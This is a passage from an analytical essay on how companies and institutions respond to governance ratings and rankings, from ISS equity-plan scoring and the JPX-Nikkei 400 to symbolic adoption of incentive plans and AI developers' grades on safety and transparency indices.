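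ISS has made this kind of selection harder. Romanek reports in *Equity Plan Proposals* that, under a rule ISS added in December 2025, it may oppose a plan that scores less than seven points on its terms, even if the plan passes overall. Suppose the pass mark is 55, and a plan earns 35 points for cost, 18 for past grants and 5 for its terms. Its total of 58 would once have been enough, but the company now needs at least two more points for the plan's terms to avoid possible opposition under the rule.

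The rule stops companies from making up for weak terms with a low-cost plan. It also creates a new threshold of seven points for companies to aim for. An analyst with the scores could check whether the number of plans scoring just above seven jumps after December 2025, then read those plans to see which terms the companies had added. If nearly all of them added the same easy-to-adopt term and kept their discretion over early release, the rule would have changed the documents more than how boards pay people.

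ISS does not publish how many points each term is worth, so companies have a reason to pay for advice, and ISS is one of the sellers. A company can buy access to the scorecard model before its annual meeting. It can also get help designing its equity plan from ISS's corporate arm, whose advisers will test different share requests and plan terms using the scorecard method and recommend wording, according to ISS-Corporate's *Design Equity Plan Proposals*.

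A company with the scoring model can look for the largest share request that will pass, which would make plans cluster near the passing score. But plans that fail the scorecard are seldom voted down. Hauder reports that shareholders rejected fewer than 1 per cent of equity plan proposals at the larger American companies his firm tracked. Failing mainly means that a company has to work harder to persuade its shareholders, and presumably some companies decide that the work is worth it.

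### Boards with exactly two women

Companies can also cluster at a number that no written rule sets. In *Diversity Thresholds*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2018) examined the boards of S&P 1500 companies at a time when the typical board had two women. Significantly more boards had exactly two women than chance would predict.

Here the expected number comes from probability instead of a curve through neighbouring bands. As an invented example, if women held 15 per cent of all seats and every board had nine members, filling the seats at random would give about 26 per cent of boards exactly two women. A share well above that would suggest that boards were aiming at two. A real comparison has to allow for boards differing in size and some industries having more women directors than others.

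Chang and colleagues attribute the result to scrutiny. When outsiders are watching, people who choose a group's members try to make a good impression by matching the diversity of similar groups. The pattern, which *Diversity Thresholds* calls "twokenism", was stronger among more visible companies. The researchers also ran four experiments on decisions of this kind, which matter because counting boards cannot reveal why anyone chose a particular director.

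The surplus of boards with exactly two women is also not enough to tell how many women those boards would otherwise have had. Some might have had one and added another because of the pressure. Others might have stopped looking once they matched their peers, when they would otherwise have appointed a third. The surplus could therefore mean more women on boards or fewer. To find out, a researcher would have to follow individual boards over time and see whether those with two women became less likely to choose a woman for the next vacancy.

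### Rated and unrated companies

The third test is difficult because rating firms do not choose companies at random. They tend to start with large ones, which attract more attention from journalists and regulators and might behave differently even without a rating. A good time to run the test is when a rating firm extends its coverage for commercial reasons, because a company then receives a rating without having done anything to prompt it.

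Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used such an expansion by KLD Research and Analytics, which rated companies' environmental and social records for investors. They tracked toxic chemical emissions at several hundred companies. Companies whose first rating was poor went on to improve more than companies with better ratings or none. As Chatterji and Toffel had predicted, the improvement was concentrated at companies that could cut pollution cheaply or had more to gain from doing so.

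Regression to the mean can distort comparisons between poorly rated companies and the rest. Some companies get a poor rating because they had an unusually dirty year, and they would have polluted less the next year without any rating. The comparison with unrated companies helps rule out this explanation, provided that those companies were already polluting at similar levels. The finding about cheap opportunities also helps, since pollution should fall after an unusually bad year whether or not further cuts are cheap.

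Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied the same ratings. They measured how many pounds of toxic chemicals were emitted each year by companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and by companies that stayed unrated. Being rated led companies to cut emissions, whatever rating they received. Rated companies cut more when more of their peers were also rated, and some unrated companies cut emissions when their peers were rated.

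This last result means that the third test can understate a rating's effect. If a rated company cuts its emissions by 10 per cent and its unrated competitor responds with a cut of 4 per cent, the comparison shows an effect of only 6 per cent. The rating has reduced emissions at both companies, but the test treats the competitor's cut as one that would have happened anyway.

Sharkey and Bromley chose KLD's ratings partly because earlier research had shown that companies responded to them. That choice is sensible for a study of how a response spreads, but it means the two studies are not independent evidence that ratings usually work. Both cover the same rating firm and the same kind of conduct.

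### Who reforms when the score is low

Poorly rated polluters improved the most, but low governance scores had a different effect in Canada. The Board Shareholder Confidence Index rated Canadian boards on public criteria, such as how many directors were independent and whether different people served as chair and chief executive. *Board reform versus profits* (Rowley, Shipilov and Greve, 2016) compared the ratings with what companies did next, using data for 2001 to 2010. It took board practices from the companies' annual proxy statements and measured profitability as return on assets.

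According to *The Mixed Results of Motivational Rankings*, a summary in INSEAD Knowledge by two of the researchers, companies tended to make the reforms that would raise their scores if their results were average or better, or if they were only slightly behind on both governance and profit. The further a company fell behind on both, the less likely it was to reform. The chief executive of one such company dismissed the index as "a check-the-box exercise" and said it was out to get them.

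The researchers think that managers put profit ahead of goals that outsiders set, and that criticism makes managers of struggling companies defensive. The first claim is convincing, but the second can't be tested with the index alone, because a struggling company might have neglected its board just as much if nobody had rated it. Showing that a low score made matters worse would require a comparison with similar companies outside the index.

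Ratings can mislead their users when profitable companies are more likely to adopt the scored items. Suppose 50 profitable and 50 unprofitable companies start with the same low score, and over five years 40 of the profitable ones add the scored items but only 10 of the others do. High scores will then be correlated with high profits, even if the reforms had no effect on profits. A rating firm could easily present this as proof that good governance raises profits. The order of events would reveal the mistake, because the companies were profitable before they made the reforms.

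### An index that changed profits

The JPX-Nikkei Index 400 is probably the clearest case of a score that changed how companies performed. Japanese companies had long had a low return on equity (ROE), which is annual profit divided by shareholders' equity. In 2014, the Japan Exchange Group and the media company Nikkei launched the index, choosing its 400 companies largely for profitability, and the government's pension fund adopted it as a benchmark. The press covered each year's additions and removals closely, and people began to call the index "the shame index".

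The exchange starts with 1,000 large, heavily traded companies and ranks them by

score = 0.4 × ROE rank + 0.4 × operating profit rank + 0.2 × market value rank.

ROE is a three-year average, and operating profit is a three-year total. The exchange can adjust the list for governance and disclosure, but by no more than ten companies a year.

Chattopadhyay, Shaffer and Wang (*Governance through Shame and Aspiration*, 2019) could calculate the ranks themselves because the formula is public. They reasoned that companies near rank 400 had the most to gain from a small improvement, so they compared companies ranked 301–500 with companies ranked 501–800, before the index (2010–2012) and after it (2014–2016). Ranks change every year, so a company could be near rank 400 one year and far from it the next.

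In the simplest version of the test, ROE rose by 1.8 percentage points among the lower-ranked companies and by 4.6 points among those near the threshold, a difference of 2.8 points. The rise among lower-ranked companies may reflect the corporate governance reforms Japan was making at the same time, so attributing all 4.6 points to the index could overstate its effect. If some of the lower-ranked companies were also trying to get into the index, the 2.8-point difference would underestimate its effect.

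With controls for industry, size, current ROE and other characteristics, the estimate was 2.4 percentage points. That was 40 per cent of the ROE that companies near the threshold had before the index, which implies a starting ROE of about 6 per cent. Index members in this group would have dropped an average of 83 places in the ranking if their ROE had fallen by 2.4 points.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether companies at these ranks might have improved anyway. They applied the formula to earlier years, as if the index had begun on each of five earlier dates, and found no significant effect for any of them. The real effect was also larger among companies closest to the threshold, as it should be if managers were competing for places in the index.

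Managers seem to have cared about status. Membership brought companies no significant benefit in financing, sales or executive pay, though the press paid more attention to those that joined or left. Companies in the older and better-known Nikkei 225 index responded more strongly than others, even though they had less to gain from more attention from investors. Amada, a toolmaker in the Nikkei 225, missed the first list, and its president announced that to get in, it would improve its use of capital and appoint independent directors.

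It is harder to tell whether the companies improved than whether their ROE rose, because a company can raise its ROE without making anything more efficiently. A company with equity of 100 and profit of 6 can buy back shares worth 20, which raises its ROE from 6 to 7.5 per cent if profit stays the same. Or it can cut research spending by 1, which raises its ROE to about 7 per cent before tax.

The companies near the threshold raised ROE mainly by earning more profit on their sales, partly because they spent less on research and development. They did not appear to manipulate the timing of income and expenses in their accounts, and they did not cut investment, jobs or average pay. Their market values rose, so investors seem to have approved. Some of the research may well have been wasteful in companies with years of low returns. But investors can see this year's higher profits more easily than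 the products a company will lack in ten years, so the rise in market value does not rule out a real loss.

The design of the index makes some shortcuts less attractive. A buyback raises ROE but reduces the company's market value, which also counts towards the score, and issuing shares does the reverse. Because ROE is averaged over three years, a one-year jump of 2.4 points adds only 0.8 points to the figure that the exchange ranks. These features don't discourage a company from cutting research spending, which raises both ROE and operating profit.

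### Law schools that could not ignore their ranking

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to satisfy outsiders with formal structures without changing their core work. American law schools wanted to respond this way to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*, which many of their deans considered a poor guide to legal education. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) uses interviews with people in the schools to explain why the schools failed to do so.

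The ranking used reputation surveys, spending, applicants' test scores and graduates' employment, among other things. A law school has to admit different students to improve its students' test scores; it cannot do so by setting up a committee. Schools therefore directed scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, and the ranking began to shape decisions about admissions and budgets. Small differences could also move a school several places, and applicants, employers and former students saw the result.

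Sauder and Espeland argue that outside pressure was only part of the reason. Staff, including those who thought the method was bad, became anxious about the ranking and started to judge their own school by it. Administrators who tried to manipulate the figures became more preoccupied with them, because they had to monitor them all the time. Once people inside an organisation adopt a measure in this way, nobody is left to stop it from influencing their work.

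Their study is qualitative, so we cannot tell from it how much of the change in admissions came from the ranking. But it shows that a lack of decoupling is not always good. The schools changed what they did, but the money they spent on scholarships for students with high test scores could not go to students who needed it more, and the ranking did not measure whether students learned more law.

### What separates the cases

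The cases differ in what the score counted, what it cost to improve, and who could check the result.

| Case | What counted | Cost of improving | Who could check | What companies or schools did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity plans | Plan terms, past grants, estimated cost | Low for many terms | Anyone could read the plan, but only ISS and its customers could run the model | Fitted plans to ISS's limits |
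| Pay before the 2011 votes | Contract terms, and pay compared with returns | Moderate | Shareholders, from public filings | Changed terms, to a worse share-price reaction than other pay changes |
| Canadian boards | Board structure | Moderate, and harder to justify when profits were low | Anyone, from proxy statements | Reformed, except where profit and governance were both poor |
| JPX-Nikkei 400 | ROE, operating profit, market value | High | Auditors, and anyone with the accounts | Raised ROE by 2.4 points, partly by cutting research |
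| KLD's ratings | Environmental record | Low at some companies, high at others | Anyone, from a public register of toxic emissions | Cut emissions, most of all after a poor rating |
| Law schools | Reputation, test scores, jobs, spending | High | Outsiders could check little, since schools reported many of the figures themselves | Changed admissions and budgets |

In this small set of cases, the most important difference is whether the score counted outcomes. Return on equity and emissions are results that someone wanted for their own sake, and a company cannot change them just by rewriting a document. Equity plans and board structures matter only if they lead to something else. An outcome is useful to score when the easiest way to improve it is the way the score's designers intended. Test scores are also results of a kind, but a law school can raise them by choosing different applicants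 without teaching anyone better.

Verification mattered less. Shareholders could verify every pay change that Larcker and colleagues studied, yet those changes seem to have cost shareholders money. A reliable check lets investors confirm that a company did what it reported, but that doesn't help them if the criterion is wrong. Checks matter more when the criterion is good and the figures are easy to manipulate. The Japanese index relied on audited accounts, and a 2.4-point rise in ROE would have meant much less if companies had reported unaudited figures to the exchange.

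The effect of cost depends on what the score is for. A score meant to identify well-run companies stays informative when raising it is cheap for them and expensive for others. Suppose a place in an index is worth 5 to any company, and raising ROE enough to get in costs 3 at a well-run company and 9 at a badly run one. Only the well-run company will do it, so investors can infer from membership that a company is well run. If companies could instead get in by setting up a committee, at a cost of 1 to either company, both would do so, and investors would learn nothing about management from membership.

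A regulator who wants cleaner air would prefer that every company find it worthwhile to cut emissions, even though the rating would then no longer distinguish between them. This would happen if, for example, the cut cost each company 3 and a good rating were worth 5. But an investor who saw only identical good ratings would have to check emissions directly to know whether the companies had cut them or had just set up committees that do nothing.

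## Testing whether an adopted measure is used

Some governance measures are easier to check than others because companies publicly report both what they adopted and what they then did. For example, a company that adopts a new pay plan describes it to shareholders and also reports what its executives receive under it.

The comparison comes down to a fraction. If a board authorises the company to buy back 10 million of its own shares and it buys 3 million, the unused part of the plan is

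1 − (3 million / 10 million) = 0.7.

James Westphal and Edward Zajac made comparisons of this kind in three studies of large American companies. Big investors were pressing these companies years before ISS introduced CGQ. The studies therefore show how companies treat measures that outsiders want, but not what changes when a measure starts to earn points in a rating.

### Incentive plans without awards

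A long-term incentive plan pays executives in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals, usually over three to six years. Investors pressed for such plans in the 1980s because they thought managers were not accountable enough to shareholders. Chief executives have a reason to dislike these plans because they make pay less certain.

A long-term incentive plan ties pay to its goals only once the board makes an award under it, and the board may never make one. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted plans but used them little or not at all. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reported that companies had made no awards under 54 per cent of the plans.

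The gap was especially common at companies that had powerful chief executives or had performed badly. This makes sense because poor results bring demands for reform, and a powerful chief executive can meet those demands on paper without accepting the risk to their own pay.

Early adopters were more likely to use their plans to align executives' interests with those of shareholders, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. A late adoption date is only a reason for an assessor to look more closely, since some companies will have waited to see whether the plans worked elsewhere.

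### How investors reacted to plans that companies never used

A company would gain little from adopting a plan it didn't use if shareholders could easily tell. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested this at 408 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991. They called an adoption symbolic if the company announced no awards under the plan, and substantive otherwise. By that definition, 102 of the 197 were symbolic.

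The definition is lenient, since an award as small as 2 per cent of total pay counted as substantive, while the average among companies that made awards was 26 per cent. The researchers also checked for companies that were merely slow to start and found none, because every company that made awards had announced them along with the plan.

They then compared each company's share performance with that of companies with similar market risk, over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement to shareholders. They also separated companies that justified the plan as serving shareholders' interests from those that did not. Alcoa, for example, told shareholders in 1988 that it was putting more of its managers' pay at risk.

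| Average two-day return above expectation | Company made awards | Company made no awards |
|---|---|---|
| All adoptions | 1.85 per cent | 2.13 per cent |
| With the shareholder-interest explanation | 2.15 per cent | 2.83 per cent |
| Without it | 1.44 per cent | 1.37 per cent |

Share prices rose about as much for unused plans as for used ones. The explanation roughly doubled the rise for an unused plan, although the researchers had earlier found that plans with and without it did not differ financially.

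These figures do not prove that investors were naive. Suppose a plan adds 4 per cent to a company's value if the company uses it and nothing otherwise, and investors know that half of all plans go unused but not which ones. They should then bid up every adopter by 2 per cent, which is about what happened. That price rise would be correct on average, but too small for companies that used their plans and too large for those that did not.

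If so, companies with unused plans should have lost the gain once shareholders noticed that no awards had followed. Westphal and Zajac looked for this loss over more than a year and found these companies still 1.96 per cent ahead. But the standard deviation they report for these companies barely rises, from 0.84 percentage points over two days to 0.90 over the longer period. It would normally be far larger over a year, more than ten times the two-day figure if each day's return is independent of the last. With that much variation, a gain of 2 per cent could easily be chance.

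The two-day result is more reliable, although the same mailing contained other news about the company. Several earlier studies also found that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, but another found no significant reaction.

### Board reforms that became less likely

The 1998 study also tested whether adopting a plan reduced pressure for other reforms. Large investors wanted companies to appoint different people as chief executive and board chair, so that chief executives would not lead the body that supervised them. In an average year about 5 per cent of companies made this change.

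Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years without using it were less likely to separate the two jobs. The estimated coefficient was −0.825, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.825, or about 0.44. A company with a 5 per cent chance of separating the jobs would have had a chance of about 2.3 per cent after adopting a plan and not using it. These companies also increased their proportion of outside directors by less than others did, though that estimate is only just significant on a one-sided test.

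Plans that companies did use reduced the odds of separating the jobs even more, to about 0.34 times what they would have been. Shareholders might accept this, because executives whose pay depends on results may need less supervision. Shareholders of a company that didn't use its plan got neither the incentive nor the supervision.

A powerful chief executive could produce the same pattern by blocking both the awards and the board reform, even if the plan had no effect on the reform. Westphal and Zajac allowed for this by controlling for signs of the board's strength, such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Those signs are crude, so controlling for them may not have removed the problem. However, the plans made more difference at companies where institutional investors held more of the shares. Outside pressure should have been strongest at those companies,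 so this finding supports the researchers' view that the plans relieved such pressure.

An index that awards separate points for an incentive plan and an independent chair counts both as improvements, although a company may use the incentive plan to put off appointing an independent chair.

### Share repurchases that companies announced but did not make

When a company buys back its own shares, it returns cash to shareholders and leaves managers less to spend on empire-building acquisitions. A repurchase plan states how many shares the company may buy but not exactly when, and the company does not have to buy any. Investors were pressing for these plans in the late 1980s, so the incentive to adopt one was again a general expectation and not a score. The 412 companies in the 2001 study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

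Westphal and Zajac tracked share repurchases for five years after companies adopted repurchase plans. In an average year, companies bought 9 per cent of the shares available under their plans. At that rate, a company would buy fewer than half the shares in five years.

The study mainly examined which companies fell short. It measured the chief executive's power with an index of how long he or she had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. Their managers had more to lose from a repurchase, which would take cash out of their control, and their boards were less able to insist on it.

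Companies also bought back less stock if they had earlier adopted an incentive plan and left it unused, particularly if the chief executive was powerful. The same was true if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not carried out repurchase plans. The researchers think executives and directors learn from such cases that a company can win approval by announcing a policy, even if it does little to carry it out.

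The estimates are fairly small. A chief executive who was one standard deviation more powerful than average reduced annual purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9. A company that had left an incentive plan unused bought about 1 point less a year than one that had used its plan in full, and about 2 points less if its chief executive was also that powerful.

Companies can also leave plans unfinished for good reasons. They may need the money for a price war, a lawsuit or a promising research project. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are unlikely to be related to the chief executive's power or the other boards the directors sit on, so they cannot explain why purchases varied with both. This is a good defence of the pattern, but we cannot tell from it how many of the unfinished plans were symbolic. Power explains only a small part of the shortfall, so ordinary business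 reasons could explain much of the rest.

Companies with more cash flow bought slightly less of what they had announced, and companies with more debt bought slightly more, so a shortage of cash is not a promising explanation. An assessor who hears that a company could not afford its plan should check whether its accounts support that.

### Ownership guidelines that most chief executives already met

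A company can also follow a policy without changing anything, if the policy requires less than people already do. Executive ownership guidelines require managers to hold a minimum amount of the company's stock, usually a multiple of their salary, so that they gain and lose along with shareholders. *All The Rage*, a working paper by Van Bekkum and Zhang (2014), collected the guidelines of S&P 1500 companies. About 14 per cent of the companies had them in 1996 and roughly 60 to 65 per cent by 2010.

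The typical guideline required chief executives to own shares worth five times their salary, but the median chief executive already owned shares worth about fifteen times their salary. A chief executive with a $1 million salary and $15 million in shares could therefore sell $10 million of them and still comply. After companies adopted guidelines, their executives owned no more shares than expected without the guidelines, and neither profits nor share returns improved.

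About 80 per cent of chief executives met their company's requirement. The others were under little pressure to comply, because few companies disclosed any penalty, most gave executives about five years, and 5.6 per cent of companies lowered the required multiple at least once. General Motors suspended its guidelines in 2008, when market conditions became severe. From 2006 to 2010, a period that included a stock market crash, the researchers found only one non-complying chief executive who bought a meaningful number of shares on the open market, and his company had recently gone public.

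The guidelines may have worked at first. Core and Larcker (2002) studied 195 companies that adopted them between 1992 and 1995, when their executives owned few shares, and found that both ownership and performance then rose. Van Bekkum and Zhang found similar gains in performance among early adopters in their own data, but not among companies that adopted from 1996 to 2005. Incentive plans had followed the same pattern, with early adopters more likely to intend to carry them out.

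Companies seem to have adopted guidelines mostly by imitating other companies. A company was more likely to adopt them if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that already had them. This link disappeared if the director had left the other board before it adopted guidelines, which suggests that directors carried the practice with them. The link became stronger after ISS added guidelines to its voting policy in 2008. But more than half the companies already had guidelines by then, so the policy cannot explain most of the spread.

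This is weaker evidence of an empty policy than an incentive plan that has made no awards. A guideline might stop a few executives from selling in a bad year, and that effect could easily disappear in an average across 1,500 companies. An assessor can check a company's guideline by asking how many executives fell below the requirement on the day the company adopted it. If none did, the company only wrote down what its executives were already doing.

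### Independent directors who leave pay unchanged

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after a series of accounting scandals, and the main American stock exchanges tightened their own rules soon afterwards. Listed companies needed a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors could sit on the committees for audit, nominations and pay. Because the structure was legally required, companies could not adopt it in name only.

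*Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015) compares 582 companies that lacked at least two of these four features with 2,827 that lacked one or none. Outsiders rose from 63 to 74 per cent of directors in the first group and from 79 to 83 per cent in the second.

One hope was that independent directors would restrain pay. Kay and Vojtech estimated what each chief executive would earn given the company's size, debt, past profits and industry, and treated anything above that as excess pay. Among companies that had overpaid before the rules took effect, excess pay rose by about 9 per cent at those with more to change, relative to the others. After adjusting for the extra pay executives expect when they are paid in risky shares and options, the rise was about 4 per cent and not statistically different from zero. The companies with more to change also did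 not replace their chief executives any faster.

An earlier study had found that the rules reduced pay, but other researchers later traced that result to two unusual companies.

Some of the new directors may have been independent only in the formal sense. The usual test looks for financial and family ties, so a director can pass it and still be the chief executive's friend. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, also looked for social ties, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. They found that 87 per cent of boards at large American companies were independent by the usual test, but only 62 per cent were when social ties also counted. Boards that were independent in both senses paid chief executives less and tied their pay and jobs more closely to performance. This may explain why the new rules did not reduce excess pay, although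 Kay and Vojtech did not measure social ties.

Kay and Vojtech prefer another explanation, that companies had already chosen a mix of controls that suited them. A company can restrain its chief executive with outside directors, debt that has to be repaid, or a large ownership stake for the chief executive. If the law requires more of one, the company can rely less on another and keep about the same amount of control. Chief executives' ownership did fall by about 0.7 percentage points more at the companies that had more to change. Those companies' debt rose, which is harder to explain as a substitution, but Kay and Vojtech suggest that independent boards make borrowing cheaper.

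This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the rule did little good but no harm. However, the fall in ownership came mainly from companies whose managers were best protected from shareholders, where a chief executive could most easily sell shares against the board's wishes. That fits the explanation poorly, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Ineffective directors would also explain why pay and turnover stayed the same. Deciding between the two explanations would require records of what the new directors discussed and opposed.

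### Poison pills that a company can bring back

Companies can sometimes earn points by removing a measure, such as a poison pill. A pill lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes the takeover far more expensive. Many investors dislike pills because they can protect bad managers. Kay and Vojtech measured how well managers were protected with the E index, which counts six provisions and adds a point if a company has a pill. CGQ also scored takeover defences, so scoring was part of the pressure to remove pills.

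A board can usually adopt a poison pill within a day and without a shareholder vote. Coates (2000) argued in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill* that almost every company therefore has one in reserve, whether or not it shows up in the data. Catan (2019) concluded in *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* that having a pill in place when no bidder is in sight makes little difference to a company's value. A company that drops its pill can improve its score while its board keeps the same power, so an assessor has to check whether the board can still adopt a new one on its own.

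An unused power can deter people, but only if they expect someone to use it. A bidder who knows that the board could adopt a poison pill overnight will negotiate with the board or look elsewhere, so the power affects takeovers even at companies that have never used it. An incentive plan without awards has no such effect, because no executive earns more or less under it.

### What to ask about a committee or policy

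Committees are harder to check than buybacks because outsiders cannot count what they do, but some evidence on them is encouraging. Abweny, Afrifa and Iqbal (2024), in *The Complementarity and Substitution Effects of CSR-Focused Governance Mechanisms on CSR Decoupling*, examined 2,163 annual observations of companies listed in London between 2007 and 2017. Companies with a board committee on social responsibility had a smaller gap between what they reported and how they performed, especially if they also published a separate report on the subject.

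Companies set up such committees voluntarily, so those that already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to have one. A smaller gap can also mean that a company described its conduct more accurately without improving it. The committees may still be useful in either case, but an assessor who cares about a company's decisions needs to ask about them directly.

| Question | Answer that suggests real use | Answer that calls for more checking |
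|---|---|---|
| What has it refused, delayed or changed? | A dated case, with the proposal before and after | The number of meetings |
| How many people or projects fell short when it began? | Several, and they had to change | None |
| What happens when someone does not comply? | A penalty that the company has applied | More time, or a lower requirement |
| Who can suspend it or bring back what it replaced? | Someone other than the people it restrains | The managers it restrains, without telling anyone |
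| What did the company drop or postpone when it adopted it? | Nothing, or something less effective | A stronger control |
| What became of the company's earlier policies? | It carried them out, or explained why not | It announced them and did little |

The answer to the first question means little until the assessor knows how many decisions the committee could have changed. Suppose a good risk committee would change one product launch in five. The chance that it would change none of *n* launches is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three launches and about 9 per cent for eleven. Three unchanged launches are therefore weak evidence that a committee is idle, while the imaginary manufacturer's eleven would be a reason to investigate further.

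If the manufacturer says its committee works by deterrence, it should be able to support that with earlier drafts, a project that someone abandoned after asking the committee's staff, or an engineer who can describe what the team changed and why. It should also be able to say who could stop a launch tomorrow and whether that person would need the sales director's agreement.

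## How AI developers' disclosures have moved under safety indices

Regular indices of AI developers began only in 2023, so researchers have a few sets of scores, rather than decades of filings, in which to look for gaps between what these companies adopt and what they do. It matters whether a score covers the promises in a company's policies, its public disclosures or its actions.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scores the text of published safety frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure by companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), awarded a point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company made public. A developer that reports how much energy it used to train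 its model gets the point whether the figure is high or low. A developer that does not have the figure can sometimes earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures a mix of text, disclosure and conduct. It grades safety frameworks on their text, using SaferAI's list of indicators. Its grades for information sharing mostly measure disclosure. Its grades for current harms come closest to measuring conduct, because they cover reported incidents and models' performance on outside safety tests. Even for these grades, the institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

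### The AI Safety Index in summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Three of these are risk assessment, governance, and existential safety, which means plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June, including answers to a 35-question survey.

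The reviewers each decide how much weight to give an indicator, and the institute averages their grades. A company therefore cannot work out how a new policy will affect its grade, whereas it can with ISS's equity plan model. This makes the index harder to game precisely, but it also makes a change in grade harder to explain.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the 2026 survey |
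|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | D | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− | No |

Small changes in these letter grades mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and Meta's 1.32 was 0.02 above the minimum for a D+. If four reviewers grade each domain, and two of them had marked OpenAI one notch higher in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.025, enough to keep its C+. Since the winter edition, the institute has also added two indicators on harm, covering safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer has joined the panel. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but both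 companies it overtook received lower grades than before.

Some of the indicators take little effort to satisfy. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern whether a company signed a statement, joined a voluntary scheme or filled in a questionnaire, and one of those five is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet each received a D− for safety frameworks, partly for signing commitments that one reviewer dismissed as generic.

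A low grade can also reflect a different way of working. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the method penalises developers who release their models' files, because those developers' customers decide which safeguards to add. Chinese developers work under binding rules on security assessments and filings, so some of what they do may appear in dealings with regulators instead of in a public framework. An assessor should not treat a missing document as proof that a company lacks the practice, though neither point shows that these companies are safe.

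### Why transparency scores rose and fell

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of this movement came from changes in which developers the researchers scored and how they scored them, rather than from developers disclosing more and then less.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports for publication, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of it earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37. Most of the rise may therefore have come from information that companies disclosed in the reports the index requested. Some of this information was easy to provide. Several companies,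 for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. It also made some of the other indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing in general terms what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The number of companies preparing their own reports halved to seven, and the researchers wrote reports on six others from public sources. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

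The index also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies it had also scored in 2024 averaged 49, about 6 points less than the year before. So most of the 17-point fall came from the change in which companies the researchers scored. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

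Part of the fall came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained its model on. Mistral lost a point because its conduct changed. Anyone could download its 2024 flagship model, but not its 2025 flagship. Companies' answers also became longer but weren't always more informative. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by stating that the information was proprietary.

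Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, possibly because they were already more open. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something a company has visibly released, such as its terms of use, where preparing a report should not help. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group was therefore somewhat more open to begin with, but the gap was much smaller than in the full index, so preparing a report probably raised scores too.

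Developers have generally disclosed little about computing power and training data throughout. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers averaged 17 per cent on questions about computing power and 20 per cent on questions about data. In 2025 the averages were 26 per cent for computing power and 15 per cent for the properties of training data, though the questions had changed. Companies have strong reasons to withhold this information, because copyright owners are suing several of them over training data and competitors could learn from the computing figures. IBM still scored 100 per cent on both. It sells mainly to businesses, which may want such assurances before they buy, so its customers may have influenced it more than the index did.

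### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model files and reporting on safety. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on the evidence that it had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

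The study is meant to score companies' conduct, but it relies only on their own descriptions of it. To treat companies fairly, the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company that protects its model files well without disclosing it therefore scores zero, while one that exaggerates its precautions could score full marks.

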